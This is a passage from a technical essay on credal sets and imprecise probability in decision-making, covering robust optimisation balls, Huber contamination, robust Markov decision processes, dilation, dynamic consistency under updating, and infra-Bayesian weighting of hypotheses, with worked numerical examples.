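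Constraints taken from data can also be too tight. One method from *Credal Learning Theory* sets the lower limit on an outcome's probability to its smallest nonzero frequency across the agent's several data sets. In the paper's example, one data set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other contains six 5s and two 6s. The number 4 gets a lower limit of 1/3 although it never appears in the second data set, so the credal set excludes the frequencies observed there. The method ignores zeros because otherwise data sets with no outcomes in common would give every outcome a lower limit of 0.

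### Balls around a model

A ball needs a central distribution q, a distance and a radius r. As the last section showed, a plain total variation ball certifies no more than its centre and radius already do. But the choice of distance matters because it determines which errors the worst distribution in the ball can contain.

The KL ball {p : KL(p‖q) ≤ r} can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability under q. If q consists of 100 equally likely scenarios, putting all the probability on the worst one gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, and any larger radius gives the same worst-case value. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) gives a general condition under which a ball is so wide that only the worst outcomes count. For total variation, this happens at radius 1.

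Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are. It is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. If one distribution puts all its probability on a demand of 100 and another puts all of it on 101, the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only one unit of demand. When a one-unit change in the outcome changes utility by at most L, the worst-case value over a ball of radius r is at most L · r below the central value. The ball includes distributions that put probability on outcomes nobody has seen, but a radius of one unit also allows a probability of 0.001 to move by 1,000 units. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) warns that a Wasserstein ball alone may lead to excessively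 costly decisions, and mentions earlier work that adds constraints on averages to prevent this.

### A small share of anything

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the contamination set in 1964. It contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is a central distribution, ε is a number between 0 and 1, and R can be any distribution at all. One can read ε as the probability that the source of P is unreliable. The worst R puts all its probability on the worst outcome, so

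worst-case value = (1 − ε) · E_P(U) + ε · (lowest utility).

For a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, ε = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) compares this set, which adds probability, with one that removes it. In the second set, the agent assumes that a share ε of its own data is junk, and the worst case deletes the best outcomes and rescales the rest. The bet is then worth 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows both adding and removing probability, and gives 0.70. So an agent should add probability if it trusts its data but expects faults later, and remove it if it suspects the data.

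The formula is useless when losses have no upper limit. A shop that pays for every unit of unmet demand has an infinite worst-case loss for any ε above 0, whatever it orders, so maximin can't rank its options. The problem matters in distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research and machine learning that minimises worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions called an ambiguity set. Chen and colleagues point out that this worst-case loss equals the upper expectation in imprecise probability, and use the connection to repair Huber's set.

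Their repair confines R to a bounded region that holds most of the true distribution. They fit the centre and shape of the region, which can be an ellipsoid, to one part of the data. Then they enlarge it until the share of the m held-out points inside exceeds 1 − γ by √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the region then holds at least 1 − γ of the true distribution. For γ = δ = 0.05, this takes at least 738 held-out points. The worst-case loss is now (1 − ε) times the average loss inside the region plus ε times the largest loss there. Standard solvers can minimise it quickly for many common losses.

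Outcomes can still fall outside the region, and the paper bounds their contribution separately. If the agent knows a limit on the root-mean-square loss, a 5% chance of landing outside adds at most √0.05, or about 0.22, times that limit. That amount can matter when the loss has heavy tails. The bound also depends on the true share of contamination, which the agent can't observe in its training data.

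Chen and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, a simulated shop orders five products, paying 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit of unmet demand. When 10% or 20% of the test cases contained surges in demand, the contamination set gave a better trade-off between average cost and variability than the KL and Wasserstein methods. Without surges, large values of ε made the orders too cautious, though the best ε did about as well as the best competing methods.

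The second problem was to predict house prices in western California from data on the east. The average error was $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ordinary training. The third was to classify online comments, where ordinary training got 89% right overall but only 2% in the worst of 16 groups. Adding contamination to a method that already guarded against changes in the groups' proportions raised accuracy from 77% to 83% overall and from 46% to 52% in the worst group, which is still only slightly better than choosing between the two labels at random.

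### A radius that shrinks with the data

When the only worry is that a sample was small, the sample itself can set the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give an example from a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. There are three states and one action. From the first state, the agent has seen ten moves: three to state 1, two to state 2 and five to state 3. A standard inequality says that total variation balls around the observed frequencies all contain the true probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the radius is

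½ · √((2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of observations for the state and action in question.

Suppose that the three states are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, so that the frequencies 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 give the next move an expected value of 0.6. If the frequencies stay the same as data accumulate, then with δ = 0.1 the set shrinks as follows:

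| Observations | Radius | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Halving the radius takes four times as much data. More states also require more data, because the inequality has to cover every event, and S states allow 2^S events. A radius of 0.1 takes 274 observations with three states but about 3,800 with a hundred. Petrik and Russell show that if the agent already knows how the states rank in value, S can replace 2^S in the formula. With a hundred states, the same radius then takes about 580 observations, because the inequality no longer has to cover events that don't matter to the agent.

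### Letting a posterior size the set

A Bayesian posterior can give a smaller set from the same data. With a uniform prior, the ten moves lead to a posterior centred on (4/13, 3/13, 6/13). The smallest ball around this centre that holds the true probabilities with the same confidence has a radius of about 0.31 instead of 0.52, which raises the worst-case value from 0.09 to about 0.27. But the agent has to rely on the prior, because the Bayesian guarantee is an average over the posterior. The standard inequality holds whatever the true probabilities are.

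Russel and Petrik (2018) had gone further in an earlier paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, observing that the set doesn't need to contain the true distribution at all. The agent wants a safe return estimate, meaning one that the policy's true return will match or exceed with, say, 95% probability. In the three-state example, the posterior probability that the expected value of the next move is at least 0.36 is about 97%, which is the level each of the three states needs for 90% confidence overall. A set containing only one distribution, with an expected value of 0.36, would therefore be safe, although that distribution is almost certainly not the true one.

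With many states, choosing the set becomes circular, because the value of each state depends on the set and the right set depends on the values. The RSVF algorithm starts with a guess at the values and builds a small set that is safe for them. It then solves the decision problem again with that set, adds the new values to its list, and repeats until the set is safe for the values it produces.

They tested RSVF on a simulated land manager who must decide when to control an invasive species, and measured the gap between the best achievable return and the safe estimate. RSVF reduced this gap by almost a factor of 2 compared with the Bayesian ball, which had already improved somewhat on the standard inequality. None of the safe estimates was too high, although 95% confidence allows a few to be, so even RSVF's sets were wider than necessary. The paper attributes this partly to approximations and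 partly to treating each state's worst case separately (a rectangular set).

The 2019 paper developed the theory and added the result about ranked states. Others, including Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023) and Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), have since combined posteriors with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues ran both methods in their shop experiment. The 2023 method came close to the contamination set at small radii, but at large radii it stopped changing, for the same reason that a KL ball around 100 scenarios does.

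### Covering the truth is not enough

A method for building credal sets has 95% coverage if the sets it produces contain the true distribution 95% of the time. Coverage is easy to achieve, since the set of all distributions always contains the true one. But under maximin, the value of each policy over that set is its worst possible outcome, so the agent learns nothing about which policy to choose.

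*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures efficiency, defined as 1 minus the average width of the probability intervals for the possible labels. Even together, coverage and efficiency can mislead. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and its set fixes the probabilities of eight exactly but lets the other two vary by 0.5. Its efficiency is 0.9, but the set doesn't help with a decision that depends on which of those two labels is right. Coverage is also an average over cases, so a method with 95% coverage could miss the truth in all of the rare cases where a mistake is serious.

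Coverage also refers only to the distribution that produced the data, which may later change. In the three-state example, suppose the true probabilities move by 0.05 in total variation after the data come in. A set based on 100 observations probably still contains them, but a set based on 10,000, with its radius of 0.02, almost certainly doesn't. The part of the radius that allows for sampling error should shrink as data accumulate, but an allowance for later changes, like Huber's ε, should stay.

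### Sets learned from data

Much recent work is on training classifiers that output a credal set for each case. The most common approach is to train the same neural network several times from different random starting points. The set is then either the convex hull of the networks' predictions or a box that limits each label's probability to the range between its lowest and highest predicted values. The box is easier to handle but often wider, like other sets built from intervals alone.

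Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that disagreement between such networks mainly shows how sensitive training is to its random start. Their method, CreDRO, trains each network on a different share of the hardest examples in each batch, from half to all, so that the networks' disagreement reflects different assumptions about how far future data might differ from past data. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier credal methods.

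Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) take the criticism further in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They argue that if a set comes from disagreement among models trained on the same data, its width depends on the training procedure and not on the case at hand. The models may all be confident about an image that resembles nothing in their training data. When Löhr and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted images of blood cells, accuracy fell sharply but the sets from earlier methods barely widened. In a test of whether wider uncertainty identifies unfamiliar images, CreDRO scored within 0.001 of an ordinary ensemble on all four image collections, despite its different training.

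Several of the newer methods use relative likelihood instead. They keep every model that gives the training data at least α times the probability that the best-fitting model gives them. If a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, setting α = 0.15 keeps every chance of heads from 0.22 to 0.78. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range narrows to 0.47 to 0.53. When there is one unknown parameter and plenty of data, this α corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers and finds that lowering α raises coverage but lowers efficiency.

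Searching for all the plausible networks takes a lot of computation. Hofman and colleagues instead start from one trained network and raise or lower its score for a label, by the same amount for every example, until the likelihood of the training data falls to α times its original value. The two extremes give the interval for that label. Because this needs no retraining, they could apply it to large existing models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. They checked coverage on images that many people had labelled, taking the spread of the human labels as the true distribution. The method offered a wide choice of trade-offs between coverage and efficiency. It was slightly worse than ensembles at spotting unfamiliar images, as would be expected when the permitted shift is the same for every image.

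Löhr and colleagues make the allowance depend on the case. Their method counts the training examples near the new one, giving closer examples more weight, where "near" refers to the network's internal representation of the images. If the weighted count is e and the local label frequencies are p̂, the plausible distributions p are those with

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/α)/e.

The set is small when there are plenty of similar examples and includes nearly everything when there are almost none. On the corrupted blood-cell images, the sets widened as accuracy fell. The method depends on the network having a good representation, and it has no formal coverage guarantee yet.

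A driving simulation in the same paper shows what such a set adds to a point estimate. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. Until the data include a crash, the point estimate of the danger is zero. At α = 0.15, the set would still include crash rates up to 0.32 after five crossings of a cell without a crash. The agent with credal sets never crashed, whereas an agent with the same attitude to risk but only point estimates took the short route until it had enough data.

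The credal set only partly explains this clean record. Both agents also judged a route by the average of its worst outcomes. The short route was better in expectation, so plain maximin would have taken it once the crash rate was well known.

### Is the edge as arbitrary as a prior?

A critic of credal sets can say that they only replace an invented weight with an invented limit. In the choice between the bold and cautious policies, a Bayesian switches when the weight on model 2 passes 6/29, and maximin switches when the upper limit on that weight passes 6/29. If nobody can defend a weight of 0.20 over one of 0.21, it is hard to see how anybody could defend a limit that precisely. The shape of the set must also be chosen. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists about ten non-standard variants of optimal transport, the family of distances that includes Wasserstein.

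Sometimes the edge of the set is known, as when someone has counted the balls and reports that at most 25 are red. Data can also determine it. Hofman and colleagues stress that relative likelihood needs no prior, and one can check the error rate of a 95% confidence region in simulations. But somebody still has to choose α or the confidence level, as well as the class of models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the set of weightings in their kind of training is a subjective design choice.

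A more useful reply is that the agent may not need to specify the set's exact boundary. Suppose that in the three-state example it could take a guaranteed 0.4 instead of the uncertain move with expected value 0.6. The uncertain move has the better worst case for every radius below 0.2, and by the standard formula 69 observations are enough to bring the radius below that threshold. The agent then only has to decide whether the true probabilities could be more than 0.2 away from the observed frequencies. A Bayesian can check a range of priors in the same way, so this reply defends credal sets but doesn't show that they are better than priors.

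None of this determines how much to allow for future change. Chen and colleagues say that training data alone cannot identify the true ε, and they treat it as a budget for robustness. For the house prices, they tuned ε by holding out blocks of land within the eastern region and checking how well the model predicted prices there at each setting. This works to the extent that the west differs from the east in the same way parts of the east differ from each other.

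## Credal sets over time: updating and planning

When an agent learns that an event E has happened, a simple way to update its credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. Each distribution P that gave E positive probability becomes P(· | E), and the agent drops the rest. A maximin agent then evaluates each policy by its lowest expected utility over the updated set.

A maximin agent that uses this update may abandon the plan it chose in advance, which a Bayesian never does. Its credal set can also be wider after it receives evidence than before.

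### An observation that widens the set

The *Imprecise Probabilities* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle by Roger White. An agent knows nothing about a proposition X. Someone takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, then paints over the original markings. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

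Let x be the probability that a member of the credal set gives to X. The coin shows "X" if X is true and it landed heads, or if X is false and it landed tails. This has probability x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. The first case alone has probability x/2, so

P(heads | "X" is up) = (x/2)/(1/2) = x.

Before looking, every member gave heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, their probabilities for heads cover every value from 0 to 1. If the coin had shown "not X", each member's probability for heads would have been 1 − x, which spans the same range. This widening is called dilation.

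Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before looking, the agent values the purchase at 0.1 under every member. After looking, the purchase's worst-case value is −0.4, whichever side is up. The agent knows in advance that it will turn down a ticket it now wants, so it would pay up to 0.1 on top of the price to buy the ticket without looking. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information.

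White took dilation as a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. He argued that if an agent knows its probability for heads will be [0, 1] tomorrow whatever it sees, that probability should already be [0, 1] today. One reply is to think of the set's members as a committee. Those who believe X treat seeing "X" as evidence for heads, and those who doubt X treat it as evidence for tails. They agreed about the coin before and disagree now, but none of them has reasoned badly. Another reply is that the two possible updated sets differ even though they give heads the same interval, because heads goes with X in one and with "not X" in the other.

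These replies make the agent's beliefs look reasonable, but they don't help with the ticket.

### A hint about the urn

The same problem arises without any hidden writing in the three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Let λ again be the probability of black. Suppose the agent wins if the ball is yellow, and can also bet on red or black after learning whether it is yellow.

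Before the hint, "black or yellow" guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning and "red or yellow" guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Under the plain update, the chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + λ), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the higher worst-case chance, so the agent switches to red.

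An agent that always does this is in effect following the policy "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3, although 2/3 was available. It would do better not to receive the information. The original plan was attractive as a hedge, since there are many yellow balls when there are few black ones. The plain update removes the hedge by removing yellow from the calculation.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that other well-known update rules can also make the agent abandon its plan in this urn. One is maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the members of the credal set under which the news was most probable. Here only λ = 2/3 remains, so black has a 2/3 chance and the agent keeps its planned bet on black. But if yellow paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and the same rule would make it switch to black.

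### Carrying the rest of the plan along

To keep the plan, the agent can leave the probabilities unnormalised and add the expected utility that the plan would have earned if E had not happened. Each continuation then has the score

min over P of [ Σ P(h) · U(h) over histories in E + Σ P(h) · U(h) over histories outside E ],

where the second sum uses the payoffs fixed by the plan. For the urn, after the news that the ball isn't yellow:

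| Bet | Red and black part | Offset from yellow | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 2/3 − λ | 1 − λ | 1/3 |
| Black | λ | 2/3 − λ | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent bets on black, as planned. The two sums together are the expected utility of the whole policy, so the agent ranks the continuations exactly as it did at the start.

The rule also avoids the problem with White's coin. Suppose the agent plans to buy the ticket whichever side is up, and then sees "X". Buying scores 0.1, the same as before it looked. Refusing leaves only the payoff from the branch where "not X" came up, which is (1 − x)/2 − 0.2 and can be as low as −0.2.

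In a 1993 paper on updating, Gilboa and Schmeidler defined a family of rules that compare acts on E while holding the results outside E fixed. Maximum-likelihood updating belongs to this family. It treats the outcome outside E as the best prize, so in the urn example it gives the right answer only when yellow pays. The offset rule uses the plan's actual payoffs instead.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism makes the offset part of the belief. Each member of the set is a pair (m, b), where m assigns weights that may sum to less than 1 and b is a number. The value of an act under a member is its expected utility under m, plus b. After updating on "not yellow", the member with a given λ has weight 1/3 on red, weight λ on black, and b = 2/3 − λ. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every m sums to 1 and every b is 0, and updating one usually produces a set that no longer meets these conditions.

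### The price of keeping the plan

If yellow pays nothing, the offset is 0, and the scores are 1/3 for red and 0 for black. So two agents with the same credal set can hear the same news, face the same two bets, and choose differently because of what they would have been paid had the ball been yellow. Many decision theorists object to this because they think a choice should depend only on what can still happen, a view they call consequentialism.

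But an agent with Ellsberg's preferences can't avoid the problem by finding a better formula. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that once yellow is ruled out, the agent faces the same choice whether or not yellow would have paid. If it ignores what yellow would have paid, it must choose the same colour in both cases. But it planned to choose black if yellow would have paid and red if not, so it has to take yellow's payoff into account or break one of its plans.

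Looking back seems the lesser drawback for an agent that chose a policy in advance, because the payoff on yellow was part of what it chose. It is harder to defend for an agent that has no plan, or no record of what it would have received on the other branch.

Hanany and Klibanoff discard some members of the credal set before applying Bayes' rule, so that the agent still has an ordinary credal set after the news. Suppose λ lies between 1/4 and 5/12. Updating every member then gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. If yellow would have paid, the agent keeps only the members whose updated probability of red is at most 1/2, and it stays with black. If yellow would have paid nothing, it keeps those whose updated probability of red is at least 1/2.

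This version has to take account of even more of the past, including which options were available. Suppose the agent could also have chosen a payoff of 19/36 on both red and black. To keep preferring black to this option, the agent must now retain only members that give red a probability of at most 17/36. To keep preferring red, it must retain only those that give red at least 19/36, so the two sets no longer overlap. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a rule that leaves the agent with an ordinary credal set can preserve all the agent's plans only if the update depends on which options were available.

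### Two bets that look bad one at a time

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational agents can't have credal sets, using an example in which the agent gets no new information between choices. The agent knows from the start that it will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses 10 if a proposition H is true and wins 15 if H is false. The second wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false.

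Suppose the probability of H lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | If H is true | If H is false | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take only the first | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Take only the second | 15 | −10 | −5 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an agent is offered two bets on H. The first loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false, and the second has the opposite payoffs, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. A maximin agent that judges each bet on its own refuses both and misses this gain, while one that compares whole policies takes both. A Bayesian takes at least one, since the first is favourable when the probability of H is below 0.6 and the second when it is above 0.4. Adding the worst-case expected values of the two bets gives −10, which is too low because the first bet does worst when H is likely and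 the second when H is unlikely, so both worst cases can't occur at the same probability.

Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that even an agent choosing one bet at a time should consider what it will do next. If it has taken the first bet, adding the second turns a possible loss into a sure gain of 5, so it will take the second too. If it has refused the first, the second has a worst-case value of −5, so it will refuse that as well and end up with 0. It therefore takes the first bet, since 5 is better than 0.

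Chandler proves that a maximin agent takes at least one of the two bets, whatever the limits on the probability of H. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its first choice, expects to choose rationally later, and expects not to change its mind about H. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga acknowledged in an erratum that some rules for credal sets rule out refusing both bets.

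E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one member, still fails when the agent chooses one step at a time. Suppose one member gives H probability 1, another gives it probability 0, and both give the agent an even chance of taking the second bet whatever it does about the first. Under the first member, refusing the first bet has an expected value of 7.5 and taking it −2.5, so the agent may refuse. Refusing the second bet is then best under the other member, so the agent may refuse that too. But refusing both is not best under any member, since taking both is better by 5 under all of them. If the agent instead applies E-admissibility to the four policies, it can't refuse both.

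Elga's example therefore counts against judging acts separately much more than against credal sets. Bradley and Steele go further and defend rules that permit refusing both bets. They note that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable in value, which seems too strong.

Thinking ahead is enough in Elga's case because the agent learns nothing about H between the bets. In the urn case, an agent that uses the plain update can foresee that it will switch to red, but foreseeing the switch isn't enough to prevent it. Evaluating policies also can't help with offers the agent didn't expect. If the second bet comes as a surprise, the maximin agent will already have refused the first and will refuse the second too.

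### Sets that never cause a conflict

For some credal sets, the plain update always agrees with the original plan. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described these sets in 2003 and called them rectangular. Suppose the agent will learn whether E happened. The set is rectangular with respect to this news if it contains every combination of one member's probability for E, a second member's beliefs given E, and a third member's beliefs given that E didn't happen.

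With a rectangular set, the agent can find the worst case on each branch separately and then the worst probability for E:

worst-case value = min over q of [ q · (worst case given E) + (1 − q) · (worst case given not E) ],

where q ranges over the members' probabilities for E. No hedge connects the branches, so discarding one of them doesn't change which choice is best on the other.

The urn's set isn't rectangular. One member gives yellow a probability of 2/3, and another gives red a probability of 1/3 once yellow is ruled out. Combining them makes the probability of red 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, as if the urn held ten red balls. Another combination makes all 90 balls red. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, "black or yellow" guarantees 0 and "red or yellow" guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and does so. But to become consistent, it has given up its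 knowledge that exactly thirty balls are red. It has also lost its preference for "black or yellow", which Ellsberg's subjects shared.

Rectangularity also depends on the order in which news arrives. Epstein and Schneider's theory covers only the events the agent expects to learn about in a fixed sequence. On those events, the least selective of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keep the whole credal set and give the same result as the plain update.

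### Robust Markov decision processes

In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for planning with sets of this kind in Markov decision processes. For each state s and action a, the agent has a credal set C(s, a) of distributions over the next state. Rectangularity here means that the choice of a distribution from one of these sets places no restriction on the choice from any other. The value of a state then satisfies

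V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)) ],

where r is the reward for the step and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

To solve this, the agent guesses a value for every state, puts the guesses into the right side to get new values, and repeats. If the guesses are off by at most d, the new values are off by at most γ · d, because averaging, minimising and maximising never enlarge an error. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. Finding the inner minimum often means solving a small linear program. For a total variation ball it is simpler, since the agent moves probability from the best next states to the worst one.

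Suppose a machine earns 1 in each period that it runs, and after each period it breaks down for good with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the worst-case value V of a working machine satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V is about 3.6. If the breakdown probability were 0.05, the machine would be worth about 6.9. A maximin agent would sell the machine for 4.

The method is consistent because the best action in a state is the same whether the agent works it out in advance or on arrival. Without rectangularity the problem is usually much harder, because the worst model for one state may be incompatible with the worst model for another, so the agent has to search over all the states together.

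Allowing every worst case to occur at once can make the agent far too pessimistic. Suppose a boat takes one hour to cross a lake with the wind and three hours against it. The wind blows the same way all day, but the agent doesn't know which way. A return trip takes four hours in either case. A rectangular set must also include a wind that reverses and blows against the boat in both directions. The worst case then becomes six hours, so the agent prefers a train that takes five.

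The same problem arises with estimates from data. If an agent has estimated the transitions from a hundred states using independent samples, it is very unlikely that all hundred estimates are wrong in the most harmful direction, but a rectangular set built from a hundred separate confidence regions includes that possibility.

A rectangular set can also prevent learning. After the machine has run for fifty periods without breaking down, the recursion still allows a breakdown rate of 0.2, although a machine with that rate would last that long only about once in 70,000 cases. The set treats each period separately, so what happens in one period doesn't narrow the range for the next.

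### Can a completely open set learn?

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, raises a related problem for agents that start with no information. An urn contains either only green marbles or exactly one tenth green marbles. The agent has no idea which, so the members of its credal set give the all-green hypothesis every probability h from 0 to 1. It draws a green marble, and each member's h becomes

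h/(0.1 + 0.9h).

A member that started at 0 stays at 0, one that started at 1 stays at 1, and the rest move up but still cover everything in between, so the interval is still [0, 1]. If the agent puts each marble back, the interval will be the same even after four billion green draws.

The problem remains even if the set excludes the two endpoints. Each green draw multiplies the odds of the all-green hypothesis by 10, but after any number of draws, some member of the set still gives the hypothesis a low probability because its prior odds were so low.

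Rinard also argues that a completely open set misdescribes ignorance. Someone should be more confident of drawing green from an urn known to hold only green marbles than from one with unknown contents, so no member of the set should give green a probability of 1 for the unknown urn. Comparing the unknown urn with one known to hold 999,999 green marbles and one white one also rules out probabilities of 0.999999 and above.

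The obvious remedy is to start with a slightly narrower set. Walley held that a completely open set is a trivial model but that a nearly open one can lead to reasonable conclusions. If h starts between 0.00001 and 0.99999, six green marbles raise the lower limit to about 0.91, though the endpoints are still arbitrary. Rinard would use such an interval only to exclude the values outside it, without claiming that every value inside is a live possibility.

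Narrowing the interval is not always enough for a credal set to learn. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) note in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that a set also fails to learn if the members at its limits do not change with the evidence. Suppose one member assigns probability 0.1 to heads on every toss of a coin, whatever came before, and another assigns 0.9. The plain update leaves both unchanged, so the interval for the next toss is still [0.1, 0.9] after a thousand heads. A Bayesian with the same two models would learn quickly by shifting weight from one to the other, but a credal set does not assign weights to its members.

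A different remedy, Alpha Cut, applies the relative-likelihood test from the last section to the members of the set and discards those that fall below the threshold α. In Rinard's urn, with α = 0.15, two green draws raise the lower limit from 0 to 0.94 if the agent applies the rule to both draws together, but only to 0.85 if it applies the rule after each draw. The result therefore depends on how the agent divides up its evidence.

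Peden and colleagues find other faults in Alpha Cut. With α = 0.75 and a completely open set, one head raises the interval for heads on a coin to [0.75, 1], but another 199 heads don't change it. They also simulated players who repeatedly bet on coin tosses, using wide but not completely open sets. These players gave the highest expected payoff more weight than the lowest, so they weren't using maximin. Alpha Cut players did no better than players with the plain update, and when the coin was strongly biased, both earned less than a Bayesian with a uniform prior. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) proposes an update that takes account of how confident the agent is in its beliefs. It includes the plain and maximum-likelihood updates as special cases, and Hill reports that it avoids their problems with complete ignorance.

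Evaluating whole policies solves part of the problem without changing the set. Suppose the agent must bet on one of Rinard's two hypotheses after seeing four draws, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Under the plain update, both bets have a worst-case value of −1 after four green marbles. The policy "bet on all-green if all four marbles are green, and otherwise on one-tenth" does much better. It always wins if the urn is all green, and if the urn is one-tenth green it loses only when all four draws are green, which has probability 0.0001. Its worst-case value is therefore 0.9998, even though the set is completely open. An agent that picks this policy in advance, or that updates with an offset, responds well to the evidence.

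The agent is still cautious when it can only bet on all-green or decline. After four green marbles, betting has a worst-case value of −0.0001 and declining guarantees 0, so it declines.

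## Learning which set of models holds

The agent that declined the bet after four green marbles had no weights on its hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, the agent puts a prior weight on each of several credal sets and takes the worst case only within each set.

### Weights between sets, worst cases inside them

A hypothesis in this theory is a partial description of the environment. For example, it might fix the chance of heads on odd-numbered coin tosses and leave the even-numbered ones open. For each policy π, hypothesis i therefore gives a credal set C_i(π) of distributions over histories, where an ordinary model would give a single distribution. With weight w_i on hypothesis i, the policy's value is

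Σ w_i · [ min over P in C_i(π) of E_P(U) ].

If every C_i(π) has only one member, the formula gives the Bayesian value, because there is nothing to minimise over. If there is only one hypothesis, its weight is 1 and the agent follows plain maximin.

Suppose each odd-numbered toss has a 0.9 chance of heads under hypothesis A and a 0.1 chance under hypothesis B, whatever came before. Neither hypothesis constrains the even-numbered tosses. Each has weight 1/2. The agent watches toss 1 and can then bet on heads at a later toss, winning or losing 1.

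| Policy | Worst case under A | Worst case under B | Weighted value | Worst case over both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If toss 1 is heads, bet on heads at toss 3 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| If toss 1 is heads, bet on heads at toss 2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The weighted agent bets on toss 3 but not on toss 2. A maximin agent that puts every model that A or B allows into one set makes neither bet. Both hypotheses give toss 1 a single probability, so after a head the weighted agent can use Bayes' rule, which raises A's weight to 0.9. When a hypothesis allows a range of probabilities for an observation, the agent needs the offset update from the last section.

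The worst member of each set can be chosen independently, so the weighted sum of the minima equals a single minimum over all mixtures Σ w_i · P_i with one P_i from each hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore a maximin agent with a particular credal set, and it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. In the example, every member of that set gives A and B equal shares, while the agent in the last column must consider that B might be certain.

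### Does the agent expect the worst of everything?

Kosoy argues that a worst-case reasoner assumes the worst only about things it has no way of learning. This is a reply to the objection that such a reasoner should be paralysed, since for all it knows it will have a stroke in the next few seconds whatever it does. On Kosoy's account, some hypothesis in the prior puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

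The formula supports this reply in one respect. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.1 permits every model. Under plain maximin, adding those models to the set would make all policies tie. With weights, the hypothesis adds 0.1 × (lowest utility) to the value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. This is Huber's contamination formula with ε = 0.1.

What the agent can learn still depends on its list of hypotheses and on how much time it has. Suppose the prior gives weight 0.01 to a hypothesis C and the other 0.99 to A and B together. Under C, every even-numbered toss lands heads. A single bet on heads at an even toss has a value of 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the agent refuses it. But the agent could instead bet on heads at every even toss until it loses once. This policy wins 1 each time under C and loses at most 1 in total under A and B. With 100 even tosses ahead, the policy's value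 is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the agent starts betting. If C were not on the list, the agent would refuse these bets even after a million heads in a row.

### Why put weights on sets at all?

In an online discussion, a reader asked Kosoy how the weights could be justified. If the agent can't assign probabilities inside a set because the truth is too complicated to model, it is odd that the agent can assign them to the sets themselves.

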